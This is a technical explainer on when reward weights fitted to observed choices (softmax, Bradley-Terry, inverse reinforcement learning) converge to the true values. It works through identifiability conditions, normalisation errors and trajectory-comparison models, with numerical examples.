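# Statistical consistency of reward weights learned from observed choices

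## Learning a reward function by minimising log loss on choices

A reward function gives each option a number, which is higher for options a person values more. Economists call it a utility function. People find it hard to write down a reward function, even for their own preferences, so statisticians, economists and AI researchers often estimate it from behaviour. They record which option a person picked from each group, then find the reward function that makes those picks most probable. The estimate is consistent if it converges to the person's true reward function as the number of recorded choices grows. It may not converge, and a wrong reward function can still predict the recorded choices about as well as possible.

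In AI, the main reason to learn rewards from choices is that handwritten rewards go wrong. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* what reward would suit a household robot or a car in busy city traffic, and mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. For language models, learning the reward from choices is now standard. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A labeller compares two responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards higher reward) then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well.

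Roboticists use the same method on a wider range of behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human input to a robot as choices. Someone who demonstrates a movement has in effect chosen it from all the movements they could have shown, and someone who presses the off switch has chosen that over leaving the robot alone. The method is older outside AI, where food technologists apply it to taste tests and the economist Daniel McFadden applied it to travel. According to Nobel Prize Outreach (2025), in *Daniel L. McFadden*, his work helped predict how much people would use public transport.

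### The softmax choice model

The method starts from a description of the options. Each option x has a feature vector φ(x), a list of d measured properties, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

The vector w denotes the reward weights, and w* denotes their true value. The choice set S contains the options available to the person in one observed choice.

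A person who faces the same choice set twice may choose differently, so the model has to give probabilities. The softmax choice model makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(x | S; w) = exp(w·φ(x)) / Σ exp(w·φ(y)), with the sum over all y in S

Only differences in reward affect the choice probabilities, because a constant added to every reward cancels from the fraction. An option whose reward is ln 2 higher than another's is twice as likely to be chosen. With two options, x and y, the probability of choosing x reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

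Suppose, for example, that a reader picks among answers to a question and cares about two features, "cites a source" and "is brief". Answer A cites a source and is long, B is brief and cites nothing, and C is long and cites nothing. Answer D has both features, but the reader has not yet had it as an option. The true weights are w* = (ln 3, ln 2), or about (1.10, 0.69).

| Answer | φ(x) | True reward | exp(reward) | Probability from {A, B, C} |
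|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | ln 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| B | (0, 1) | ln 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| D | (1, 1) | ln 6 | 6 | not offered |

A more general version of the model divides every reward by a temperature before taking the exponential. At a high temperature the person chooses almost at random, and at a temperature near zero they almost always take the best option. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that only the ratio of reward to temperature can be learned from choices, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Setting the temperature to 1 therefore loses no generality, and it fixes the unit of the weights.

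### Where the softmax form comes from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the two-option model in 1952. They gave each item a positive worth and set the probability that one item beats another to its worth divided by the sum of the two. Worth is the exponential of reward. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledged that Ernst Zermelo seems to have had the formula first, in 1929, for chess. In the 1952 version, each item's worth is a separate free parameter. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model*, Springall later made the logarithm of worth a weighted sum of measured variables. This sum is the linear reward given above.

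One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. Tasters preferred variant 2 to variant 1 in 112 of 140 trials, and the fitted model predicts 115.9. No taster compared variants 3 and 4 with each other, but their fitted worths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply a 0.62 probability that a taster would prefer variant 3. This estimate comes from the trials that compared each of them with variants 1 and 2.

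In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same form for larger choice sets from an axiom now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. The reader in the example picks A three times as often as C, and would still do so if B were removed from the choice set or D were added.

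To get from the axiom to the softmax formula, Pitis assumes that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities depends only on the difference d between their rewards, through some increasing function ψ. With three options x, y and z, the ratio of x to z must equal the ratio of x to y times the ratio of y to z. If x's reward exceeds y's by d₁ and y's exceeds z's by d₂, then ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. With only two options, this constraint doesn't arise, and many other increasing functions of the difference would satisfy the axiom. The softmax form is therefore an extra assumption for pairwise comparisons, the kind of data developers typically collect for language models.

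Economists usually start somewhere else. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that came out as a book chapter in 1974, based the model on random utility. Here the person always takes the option with the highest utility, but that utility is r(x) plus a term that the analyst cannot see. If the unseen terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)), the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. To check this, write Z for the sum of exp(r(y)) over the choice set. The density of x's utility at a value u, times the probability that all the other utilities lie below u, equals

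exp(r(x)) · exp(−u) · exp(−Z exp(−u))

and its integral over u is exp(r(x)) / Z.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution agrees with Luce's axiom once choices from sets of three are included. With pairs alone, some other distributions give the same probabilities as the Gumbel. A given person's choices may still not follow the softmax model, and if they don't, the fitted weights generally converge to something other than w*.

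### Log loss and the fitted weights

Suppose that a person has made n choices, taking x₁ from S₁, x₂ from S₂ and so on. The log loss of a set of weights is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choices actually made:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ ln P(xᵢ | Sᵢ; w), with the sum over i = 1, …, n

Log loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A choice to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a choice with probability 1/6 adds ln 6, about 1.79. The fitted weights ŵ are those that minimise the log loss.

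Statisticians call ŵ the maximum likelihood estimate. If the choices are independent given their choice sets, the probability of the whole record is the product of the n separate probabilities, and this product, as a function of w, is the likelihood. Its logarithm is a sum, and dividing that sum by −n gives the log loss. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, the weights that maximise the likelihood also minimise the log loss. Machine-learning researchers call the procedure empirical risk minimisation. The risk is the expected loss over the process that generates the choices, and the empirical risk is the average loss over the observed choices.

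At ŵ, the derivative of the log loss is zero, so the average feature vector of the chosen options equals the average feature vector that the model predicts for the same choice sets. For example, if 45% of the chosen answers cite a source, the fitted model also predicts a 45% share for source-citing answers.

In the running example this is enough to find the fitted weights by hand. Let every choice come from {A, B, C}, and let nA, nB and nC count how often the reader picked each answer. The log loss is

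L(w) = ln(exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + 1) − (nA/n)w₁ − (nB/n)w₂

and its derivatives vanish where the model's probabilities for A and B equal nA/n and nB/n, which leaves nC/n for C. Under the softmax model the probability of A divided by that of C is exp(w₁), and the probability of B divided by that of C is exp(w₂). Hence

ŵ = (ln(nA/nC), ln(nB/nC))

so long as all three counts are above zero. Say the reader makes 60 choices and picks A 27 times, B 21 times and C 12 times. The fitted weights are then (ln 2.25, ln 1.75), about (0.81, 0.56), and the true ones are (1.10, 0.69).

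Most data sets mix many different choice sets and allow no such formula, so a computer has to search for the minimum. This search is easy because, as McFadden (1976) notes in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, the log-likelihood of the softmax model is strictly concave. The log loss therefore has no local minimum other than the global one, provided that the options differ enough in their features. McFadden had written a program to do this search in 1965, and traced his interest in the model partly to Phoebe Cottingham's work on a problem about how highway routes are selected.

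### Convergence of the loss and convergence of the weights

For any fixed w, the log loss approaches its expected value as n grows. This expected value is the population loss, and in the example it is

ln(exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + 1) − w₁/2 − w₂/3

The population loss at the true weights is (1/2) ln 2 + (1/3) ln 3 + (1/6) ln 6, or 1.011 nats. No other weights, and no other model that predicts from the same information, can do better, because 1.011 is the entropy of the reader's choices, the uncertainty that remains even when the exact probabilities are known. All-zero weights, which give each answer a probability of one third, have a population loss of ln 3, or 1.099. Learning this reader's choice probabilities for {A, B, C} can therefore reduce the loss by less than 0.09 nats per choice. Anyone who judges a fitted reward by its log loss needs to know this range, since a loss of 1.02 is very good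 but would look poor to someone who assumed the minimum was zero.

Consistency is convergence of the weights, meaning that for any margin of error, however small, the probability that ŵ misses w* by more than that margin goes to zero as the sample grows. It is easily confused with convergence of the loss, which means that the population loss of ŵ approaches the best possible value, here 1.011.

If the weights converge to w*, the population loss converges to its minimum, because it is a continuous function of the weights, but the loss can converge without the weights converging. Suppose the reader had only ever chosen between A and C. Neither answer is brief, so w₂ drops out of every probability, and the weights (ln 3, −100) reach the same minimum population loss as the true weights, 0.562 nats. More data of the same kind would never distinguish the two sets of weights, but their predictions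 for the untested answer D are very different. Offered A and D, the reader would choose D two times in three, while a model with w₂ = −100 gives D a probability close to zero.

Convergence of the loss is enough for a planner who wants to forecast next year's choices from the same menus. A developer who wants to score new kinds of answer with the fitted reward, or train a language model against it, also relies on the weights converging to the correct values.

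Choices from all of {A, B, C} determine both weights. By the law of large numbers, the shares of A, B and C among the choices approach 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so nA/nC approaches 3, nB/nC approaches 2, and the fitted weights approach (ln 3, ln 2). Even so, the loss is not a sensitive measure of error in the weights, because near the minimum the excess loss shrinks with the square of that error. The weights fitted to the 60 choices above have a population loss of 1.017, within 0.006 of the best possible, although the weight on citing a source is still about a quarter too low. The log loss on the 60 choices is 1.049 at the fitted weights and 1.055 at the true ones, so a comparison on that sample would favour the wrong weights.

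## Checking which weights the choices can determine

The reader who chose only between A and C left the weight on brevity undetermined. An analyst can detect this problem before fitting the weights, because it depends on the choice sets and their features, not on which options the reader picks. Weights are identifiable if no other weights give the same choice probabilities on the observed choice sets. When they are not identifiable, no estimation method can be relied on to converge to w*, because different values of w* would produce data with the same distribution.

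### The spanning condition

Take two weight vectors w and w′, and let v = w − w′ be the difference between them. They give the same softmax probabilities on every observed choice set exactly when

v·(φ(x) − φ(y)) = 0 for all options x and y that share a choice set

To prove this, divide the probability of x by the probability of y. The denominators cancel, which leaves

ln [P(x | S; w) / P(y | S; w)] = w·(φ(x) − φ(y))

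If w and w′ give the same probabilities, they give the same log-ratios, and subtracting one log-ratio from the other yields the condition. Conversely, if the condition holds, v·φ(x) has the same value, c, for every option x in S, so exp(w·φ(x)) = exp(c) · exp(w′·φ(x)). The factor exp(c) appears in the numerator of the softmax formula and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities agree.

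Some nonzero v meets the condition unless the feature differences span the whole d-dimensional feature space. The weights are therefore identifiable if and only if the differences span that space, counting only differences between options in the same choice set.

A choice set of k options gives at most k − 1 linearly independent differences, because the difference between any two options can be calculated from their differences from a single reference option. An analyst who collects only pairwise choices therefore needs at least d different pairs to determine d weights. In the running example, one choice set of three options is enough to determine both weights, because A minus C is (1, 0) and B minus C is (0, 1), which together span the plane.

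Choices that fail the condition still determine some combinations of the weights. For a fixed vector a, a·w is identifiable exactly when a is a linear combination of the observed feature differences. In that case a·w is the same linear combination of the log-ratios of the choice probabilities. Otherwise some vector v is orthogonal to all the differences but not to a, and adding v to the weights changes a·w without changing the probabilities of the observed choices. The same rule applies to predictions, since the predicted choice between two new options depends only on a·w, where a is the difference in their features.

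### Three ways to fail

The easiest mistake is to include a feature that has the same value for every option in a choice set. Suppose the analyst adds a third feature, "the question is about medicine". All the answers to one question share its value, so the third entry of every feature difference is zero and the choices cannot determine the third weight. If half the questions are medical, the feature still varies over the whole data set, so checking its overall spread would not reveal the problem. The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* separates variables that depend only on the choice situation from those that also depend on the option, and this feature is of the first kind. Its product with "cites a source" does vary within a choice set, so the analyst can learn whether the reader cares more about sources in medical answers, but not whether the reader likes medical answers as such.

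Preference data for language models can have this gap on a large scale. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a data set that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. A reward model fitted to it will still assign a number to every poem and every program, but the choices provide no grounds for comparing a poem's number with a program's.

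A baseline added to every option, such as an intercept (a feature that equals 1 for all of them), also cancels. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, calls the problem location shift. The baseline need not even be the same for every question. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one question and subtracting 2 from every answer to another leaves all the probabilities alone. It follows that the choices cannot show whether the reader would rather have had no answer at all. They could if "no answer" were itself an option in some choice sets, because the intercept would then be 1 for the real answers and 0 for that option. (Where the options are sequences of actions, reward shaping adds terms that cancel in a similar way over time.)

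The third failure is harder to see, because both features vary within the choice set. Suppose the reader only ever chooses between A and B. The one feature difference is (1, −1), and the reader picks A with probability 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5. The choices thus fix w₁ − w₂ = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and every point on that line fits equally well. Three of these points are:

| Weights | P(A) from {A, B} | P(D) from {C, D} |
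|---|---|---|
| (ln 3, ln 2), the true weights | 3/5 | 6/7 |
| (0.20, −0.20) | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| (−ln 2, −ln 3) | 3/5 | 1/7 |

All three sets of weights have a population loss of 0.673 nats on {A, B}, the lowest possible. Under the true weights, the reader likes both features, and D, which has both, beats C six times out of seven. The weights in the last row imply that the reader dislikes both features and that C beats D just as often. Of the six possible pairs of the four answers, only A against B has a feature difference on the line through (1, −1), so it is the only pair whose outcome can be predicted from these choices.

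### Comparisons linked by shared features

Adding a comparison between C and D to the {A, B} data would let the data determine the weights, even though it involves neither A nor B. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility*, use four options with these feature vectors to illustrate a general condition for pairwise choices. They draw a comparison graph, with a point for each option and a line between any two options the person has compared. With both comparisons included, the graph has two separate pieces, {A, B} and {C, D}.

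To apply their condition, write the features as a table with one row per option, and add one column for each connected piece of the graph, with a 1 for the options in that piece and a 0 for the rest. If there are d weights and K pieces, the weights are identifiable if and only if the table has rank d + K, which means that no column is a combination of the others. (Li and Xu also allow for known linear constraints on the weights, in which case d counts only the weights that remain free.)

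| Answer | In {C, D} | In {A, B} | Cites a source | Is brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This table has rank 4, which equals d + K = 2 + 2, so the weights are identifiable. This rank condition is equivalent to the spanning condition. If the columns were dependent, some nonzero v would make v·φ constant on each piece of the graph, so v would be orthogonal to every feature difference that the person's choices involve. The same table works for larger choice sets if the graph joins all the options that appear together.

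The weights can also be worked out by hand. The reader prefers D to C with probability 6/7, so w₁ + w₂ = ln 6, and prefers A to B with probability 3/5, so w₁ − w₂ = ln 1.5. Adding the equations gives w₁ = ln 3, and subtracting them gives w₂ = ln 2. The reader has never compared A with C, but the model predicts that the reader would prefer A with probability 3/4.

This prediction relies heavily on the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The reader might value a source less in a brief answer. To allow for that, the analyst could add a third feature that equals 1 only for answers that are both brief and sourced. The feature differences become (1, 1, 1) for D minus C and (1, −1, 0) for A minus B. Two vectors cannot span three dimensions, so these comparisons cannot determine all three weights. The original weights were identifiable from them only because the model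 ruled out this interaction in advance.

A connected graph is not sufficient either. Suppose answers contain a link exactly when they cite a source. Then the difference in "cites a source" equals the difference in "contains a link" for every pair of answers. Even if the reader compared every pair, the choices would determine only the sum of the two weights.

### A separate weight for each option

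Connectedness becomes essential when options share no features. In the original Bradley-Terry model, each item has its own free score, which is equivalent to giving each item a one-hot feature that equals 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The difference between two one-hot vectors has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so its entries sum to zero and it is orthogonal to the vector of all ones. These differences therefore never span the whole space, however many comparisons there are, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the choice probabilities.

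The standard remedy is a constraint such as "the scores sum to zero". *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that this makes the scores identifiable if the comparison graph is connected. If the graph is split into two pieces, the analyst can raise all the scores in one piece, lower those in the other, and keep the total at zero. Other linear constraints also work, provided that their coefficients do not sum to zero (*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, 2022). An analyst can therefore set one item's score to 0, but setting two items' scores equal is not enough, because they stay equal when a constant is added to both.

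With one-hot features, the true scores of A, B and C could be written as (ln 3, ln 2, 0) or, centred on zero, as (0.50, 0.10, −0.60). Both give the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so which one to use is a matter of convention.

The constraint causes errors, however, when an analyst applies it to features that do not need it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) considers linear rewards with general features and assumes that the true weights sum to zero, "to ensure the identifiability". In the running example, the weights sum to ln 6, and choices from {A, B, C} determine both of them without any constraint. Forcing them to sum to zero would make the fitted weights converge to about (0.25, −0.25). The fitted model would give brevity a negative weight, as if the reader disliked it, and would predict that the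 reader picks C a third of the time when the true figure is a sixth. A normalisation is harmless only if the model can still produce every set of choice probabilities that it could produce before.

Some models give each item its own score and add weights on shared features. A ranking of chess players might have a score for each player and a weight for playing white. The weight for playing white is identifiable in principle, because a player has white in some games and black in others. A weight on the player's height would not be identifiable, because height never changes and the scores can absorb its whole effect. Fang and colleagues draw the same distinction between static and dynamic covariates.

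An analyst who still wants a weight on a static feature has to choose a convention. Li and Xu work through a case with four items and a single feature, whose values are 0, 7, 2 and 1. The model has five parameters, a score for each item and the feature's weight, but comparisons among four items supply at most three independent differences. Li and Xu therefore add two constraints, that the scores sum to zero and that they are uncorrelated with the feature. The weight then captures everything the feature could explain, and the scores capture the rest. The choices do not support this division over any other, so the weight should not be read as the effect of the feature.

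Sparsity can replace a constraint on how the scores relate to the features. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) assumes that at most s of the feature weights are nonzero, but not which ones. Two such weight vectors can differ in at most 2s places. So if the only ambiguity for every selection of up to 2s features is a constant added to all scores, requiring the scores to sum to zero makes the model identifiable. This condition can hold even when there are too many features for the full set of differences to span the space.

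### Scale and temperature

Even when the differences span the feature space, the choices determine only the weights divided by the temperature. Fixing the temperature at 1 makes one person's weights unique but complicates comparisons between people. Suppose a second reader has the same weights as the first, (ln 3, ln 2), but chooses at temperature 2. This reader picks A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.34 and 0.24. If an analyst sets the temperature to 1, the fitted weights will approach (0.55, 0.35) as the number of choices grows. The second reader will then seem to care half as much about both features as the first, although the two care equally and the second only chooses more randomly.

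Ratios of weights do not have this problem. For both readers, w₁/w₂ is about 1.58, so a source is worth about 1.58 times as much as brevity at any temperature. Economists often report such ratios, dividing by the weight on price to express the value of every other feature in money.

The ambiguity gets worse if the model also estimates how noisy each option's reward is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each response a normal distribution with its own mean r and standard deviation s, in order to represent disagreement among labellers. Pairwise choices do not fix the level of r, nor do they fix the common scale of r and s. The remedy they propose is to add labels that record whether a response exceeds a low quality threshold τ₁ and a higher one τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal quantiles for the two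 probabilities of exceeding a threshold, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. The thresholds supply the zero point and the unit that the comparisons lack. The analyst still chooses them, and labelers must apply them the same way to every response.

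### Noise as a source of information

Reward weights are easier to learn from choices with some noise than from a person who always picks the best option. At a temperature close to zero, the reader would pick A from {A, B, C} every time, and any weights with w₁ above both w₂ and zero would predict this. Choices without noise therefore reveal only the order of the options. At temperature 1, the reader picks A over B 60% of the time. This frequency shows how strong the preference is, so we can calculate that the difference in reward is ln 1.5. But as Li and Xu note, choices made almost at random carry almost no information about reward.

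The preference strength inferred from a choice frequency depends on the assumed form of the noise. Under the softmax model, a preference that wins 90% of the time is 5.4 times as strong as one that wins 60% of the time, since ln 9 is 5.4 times ln 1.5. If the noise were normal, the ratio would be 5.1. Both models give the same order and nearly the same relative strengths here, but the data for one pair cannot show which ratio is correct.

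The strength of a preference matters when the fitted reward is used to choose between a gamble and a safe option, because a slight preference for the good outcome does not justify as much risk as a strong one. In most data sets for language models, each comparison appears only once, so the data don't show how often people would choose one option over the other. The model has to infer strength by pooling comparisons with similar features. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use other evidence of strength, such as how quickly a person answers. In their simulations, where faster answers tended to mean stronger preferences, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% as much data.

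Order alone can determine more about the weights if the features vary finely enough. Suppose brevity is a matter of degree, and a reader who never errs compares an answer with one source and no brevity to unsourced answers of brevity b. The reader chooses the sourced answer as long as w₁ exceeds b·w₂, so the choice switches when b passes w₁/w₂, which is about 1.58. Enough comparisons near that point determine the ratio of the weights, though not their size. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (2022) makes the same point about 1-bit compressed sensing, where the analyst observes only whether each of many weighted sums is positive and can still recover the direction of the weight vector.

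That paper contrasts this with matrix completion, in which the analyst fills in a table of hidden numbers, such as viewers' ratings of films, from yes-or-no observations of single cells. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2012) considers the simplest version, where each cell is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, and the analyst sees the sign of every cell. Any row and column numbers with the right signs fit these observations, so the observations don't determine the numbers' sizes. Adding suitable random noise before taking the sign makes the problem solvable, because noise changes the sign of a number far from zero less often than that of a number near zero.

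A person's uncertainty about the world can also make their preferences easier to learn, even if their choices contain no noise. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient, 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one, and q the probability of a heart attack given the evidence. Treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q, so the best policy is to treat whenever q is at least c. An analyst who sees decisions at many values of q can find c from the value of q at which the doctor starts to treat. If tests always settled the diagnosis, q would be 0 or 1, and doctors with very different values of c would make identical decisions.

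Laidlaw and Russell prove both halves of this. If q has a probability density of at least p near c, then ln(2/δ)/(pε) decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ. With a density of 1, about 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. They also show that without uncertainty, for any ε below 1/4 and any sample size, every algorithm has some value of c that it will miss by at least ε at least half the time. Their positive result assumes that the analyst knows q for each patient, which someone with only the hospital's records is unlikely to know. It also assumes a doctor who makes no mistakes, although the paper extends it to doctors who ignore part of the evidence. Uncertainty helps by varying the trade-offs, much as the range of brevity did for the reader who never erred.

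### Running the check

To check a data set, one can subtract the feature vector of one option in each choice set from those of the others, then stack the differences as rows of a matrix with d columns. If the matrix has rank d, the weights are identifiable, given the temperature. With many choices, a d-by-d matrix is more convenient. For pairwise choices, Zhu and colleagues define it as the average over the data of each feature difference times its transpose. This matrix has the same rank as the stacked differences, and its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the directions in which the weights can move without changing any probability.

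For the {A, B} data, the d-by-d matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 points along (1, 1), so the sum of the two weights is undetermined. In real data, rounding turns exact zeros into very small numbers, so the analyst has to decide which values to treat as zero. Even if the matrix has full rank, the sample may be too small, because a feature that barely varies within choice sets may require a very large number of choices to estimate its weight accurately.

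If the rank falls short, one option is to normalise the weights. Li and Xu show that setting their undetermined components to zero always gives an identifiable model with the same probabilities on the observed choice sets. For the {A, B} data this gives (0.20, −0.20), the middle row of the earlier table. Fitting software often produces the normalised weights without reporting that it has done so. The gradient of the log loss is always a combination of feature differences, so gradient descent that starts from zero weights never moves in an undetermined direction. A small penalty on the squared size of the weights has much the same effect. A program can therefore print a single, stable answer even when a whole line of weights is compatible with the data, and its forecast that D and C are equally attractive comes from the starting point or the penalty.

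It is safer to report only the identifiable combinations of weights, which here means reporting w₁ − w₂ = 0.41 and neither weight alone. Before using the model to compare two new options, the analyst can add their feature difference to the matrix as an extra row. If the rank increases, the choices do not determine the prediction. If more data can be collected, the same calculation shows which comparisons to ask for. For this reader, comparing C with any of the other three answers would be enough.

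## Choices of actions and trajectories over time

In the running example, the reader's choice of answer has no effect on later choices. But a doctor who orders a test, or a driver who changes lanes, affects what they will face next. Their choices reflect both the immediate reward and the value of what follows. An analyst who wants to learn the reward has to separate the two, which may be impossible even with unlimited data.

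A state s is the situation in which a person acts, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ after an action a. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

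### Comparisons of whole trajectories

When a labeller watches two trajectories and picks the better one, the usual model of the choice is Bradley-Terry with returns in place of rewards. If the reward is w·φ, the return is w times the discounted sum of the feature vectors along the trajectory, so the spanning condition applies to differences between these sums. The choice probabilities determine the return of every trajectory up to one additive constant, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

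The returns do not always determine the reward of each step. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′. This change is called potential shaping, and Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

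because everything except the first Φ cancels. All trajectories from s₀ therefore shift by the same amount, and no comparison between them changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for complete trajectories, shaping is the only ambiguity in the rewards of steps that can occur, provided Φ has the same value in every starting state. The rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach are completely undetermined.

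This ambiguity is harmless if a developer only wants the best policy in the same environment, but it matters if they want the weights themselves or plan to use the reward in an environment where actions have different consequences.

Shorter clips can remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if the labeller compares trajectory fragments of every length, including a single step against no steps, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible step. Their proof assumes softmax noise with a known temperature and enough observations of each comparison to learn its exact probability.

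### Summed reward and regret

Labellers usually compare clips of equal length, which causes problems for the summed-reward model. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a model identifiable if unlimited comparisons determine the set of optimal policies, which is a weaker requirement than determining the weights. They prove that the summed-reward model can fail to meet even this requirement in three situations.

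When labellers make no errors, their rankings of outcomes may not show which action is better. Suppose a safe action gives 0, and a gamble either loses 10 or wins some amount, with equal chances. A labeller who compares outcomes always ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. The ranking is the same whether the win is worth 11 or 9, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth 11.

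Adding a constant to every reward can also change the best policy when episodes can end at different times. Suppose a robot gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same. But each step now has a reward of 1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. This problem doesn't contradict the result on fragments, because comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant.

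The model also fails when each clip is one step long and the discount factor is unknown. The discount factor doesn't affect the sum for a single step, so the comparisons contain no information about it. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models treat each whole response as a one-step clip. Skalse and colleagues avoid this failure by assuming the discount factor is known.

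Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret rather than by summed reward. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Regret is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The probability of preferring a clip is a softmax over the clips' negative total regrets. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The second clip has lower regret even though its summed reward is also lower.

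With unlimited comparisons, the regret model determines the set of optimal policies, even without noise and with an unknown discount factor. It doesn't determine the reward, because potential shaping lowers V*(s) and Q*(s, a) by the same Φ(s) and so leaves every regret unchanged. Regret-based choices can therefore be less informative for estimating w* than choices based on summed reward.

The regret model assumes that labellers can recognise an optimal action. It also assumes that they judge a decision separately from how it happened to turn out, so they would rate buying a lottery ticket as a bad decision even if the ticket won. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted crowd workers' choices in a simple delivery game better than summed reward did, and that the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies.

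Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model also requires the labeller's beliefs about the environment to be correct. Suppose a labeller wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. The labeller will prefer clips in which the robot moves left, so the regret model will infer a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its summed reward plus V(s_T), the labeller's own estimate of what will follow the final state. They fit V along with the reward, so V captures the mistaken belief. They prove that the fitted reward ranks long-run outcomes correctly if some reward represents the labeller's preferences and the labeller judges each clip by the future they imagine after it.

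### Single actions by someone who plans ahead

Often the analyst has no comparisons, only a record of what someone did in each state. Machine-learning researchers call the task of learning a reward from such a record inverse reinforcement learning, and economists call the corresponding models dynamic discrete choice. The standard softmax version has three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

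V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), with the sum over all actions a

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q is the reward of an action plus the discounted value of what it leads to. As van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, economists derive these equations from Gumbel noise added to each action's reward in each period. Machine-learning researchers derive them by assuming a person maximises return plus an entropy bonus for randomness. When γ = 0, future rewards have no weight and the equations reduce to the ordinary softmax model.

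Potential shaping leaves every action probability unchanged. Replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

and try Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) as the new values. In the first equation, r′(s, a) + γ E[V′(s′)] contains γ E[Φ(s′)] once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves Q(s, a) − Φ(s), as required. In the second, subtracting Φ(s) from every Q(s, a) lowers the logarithm by Φ(s). The new values therefore satisfy both equations, and for γ below 1 no other values do. The probability of an action depends on Q − V, from which Φ(s) cancels.

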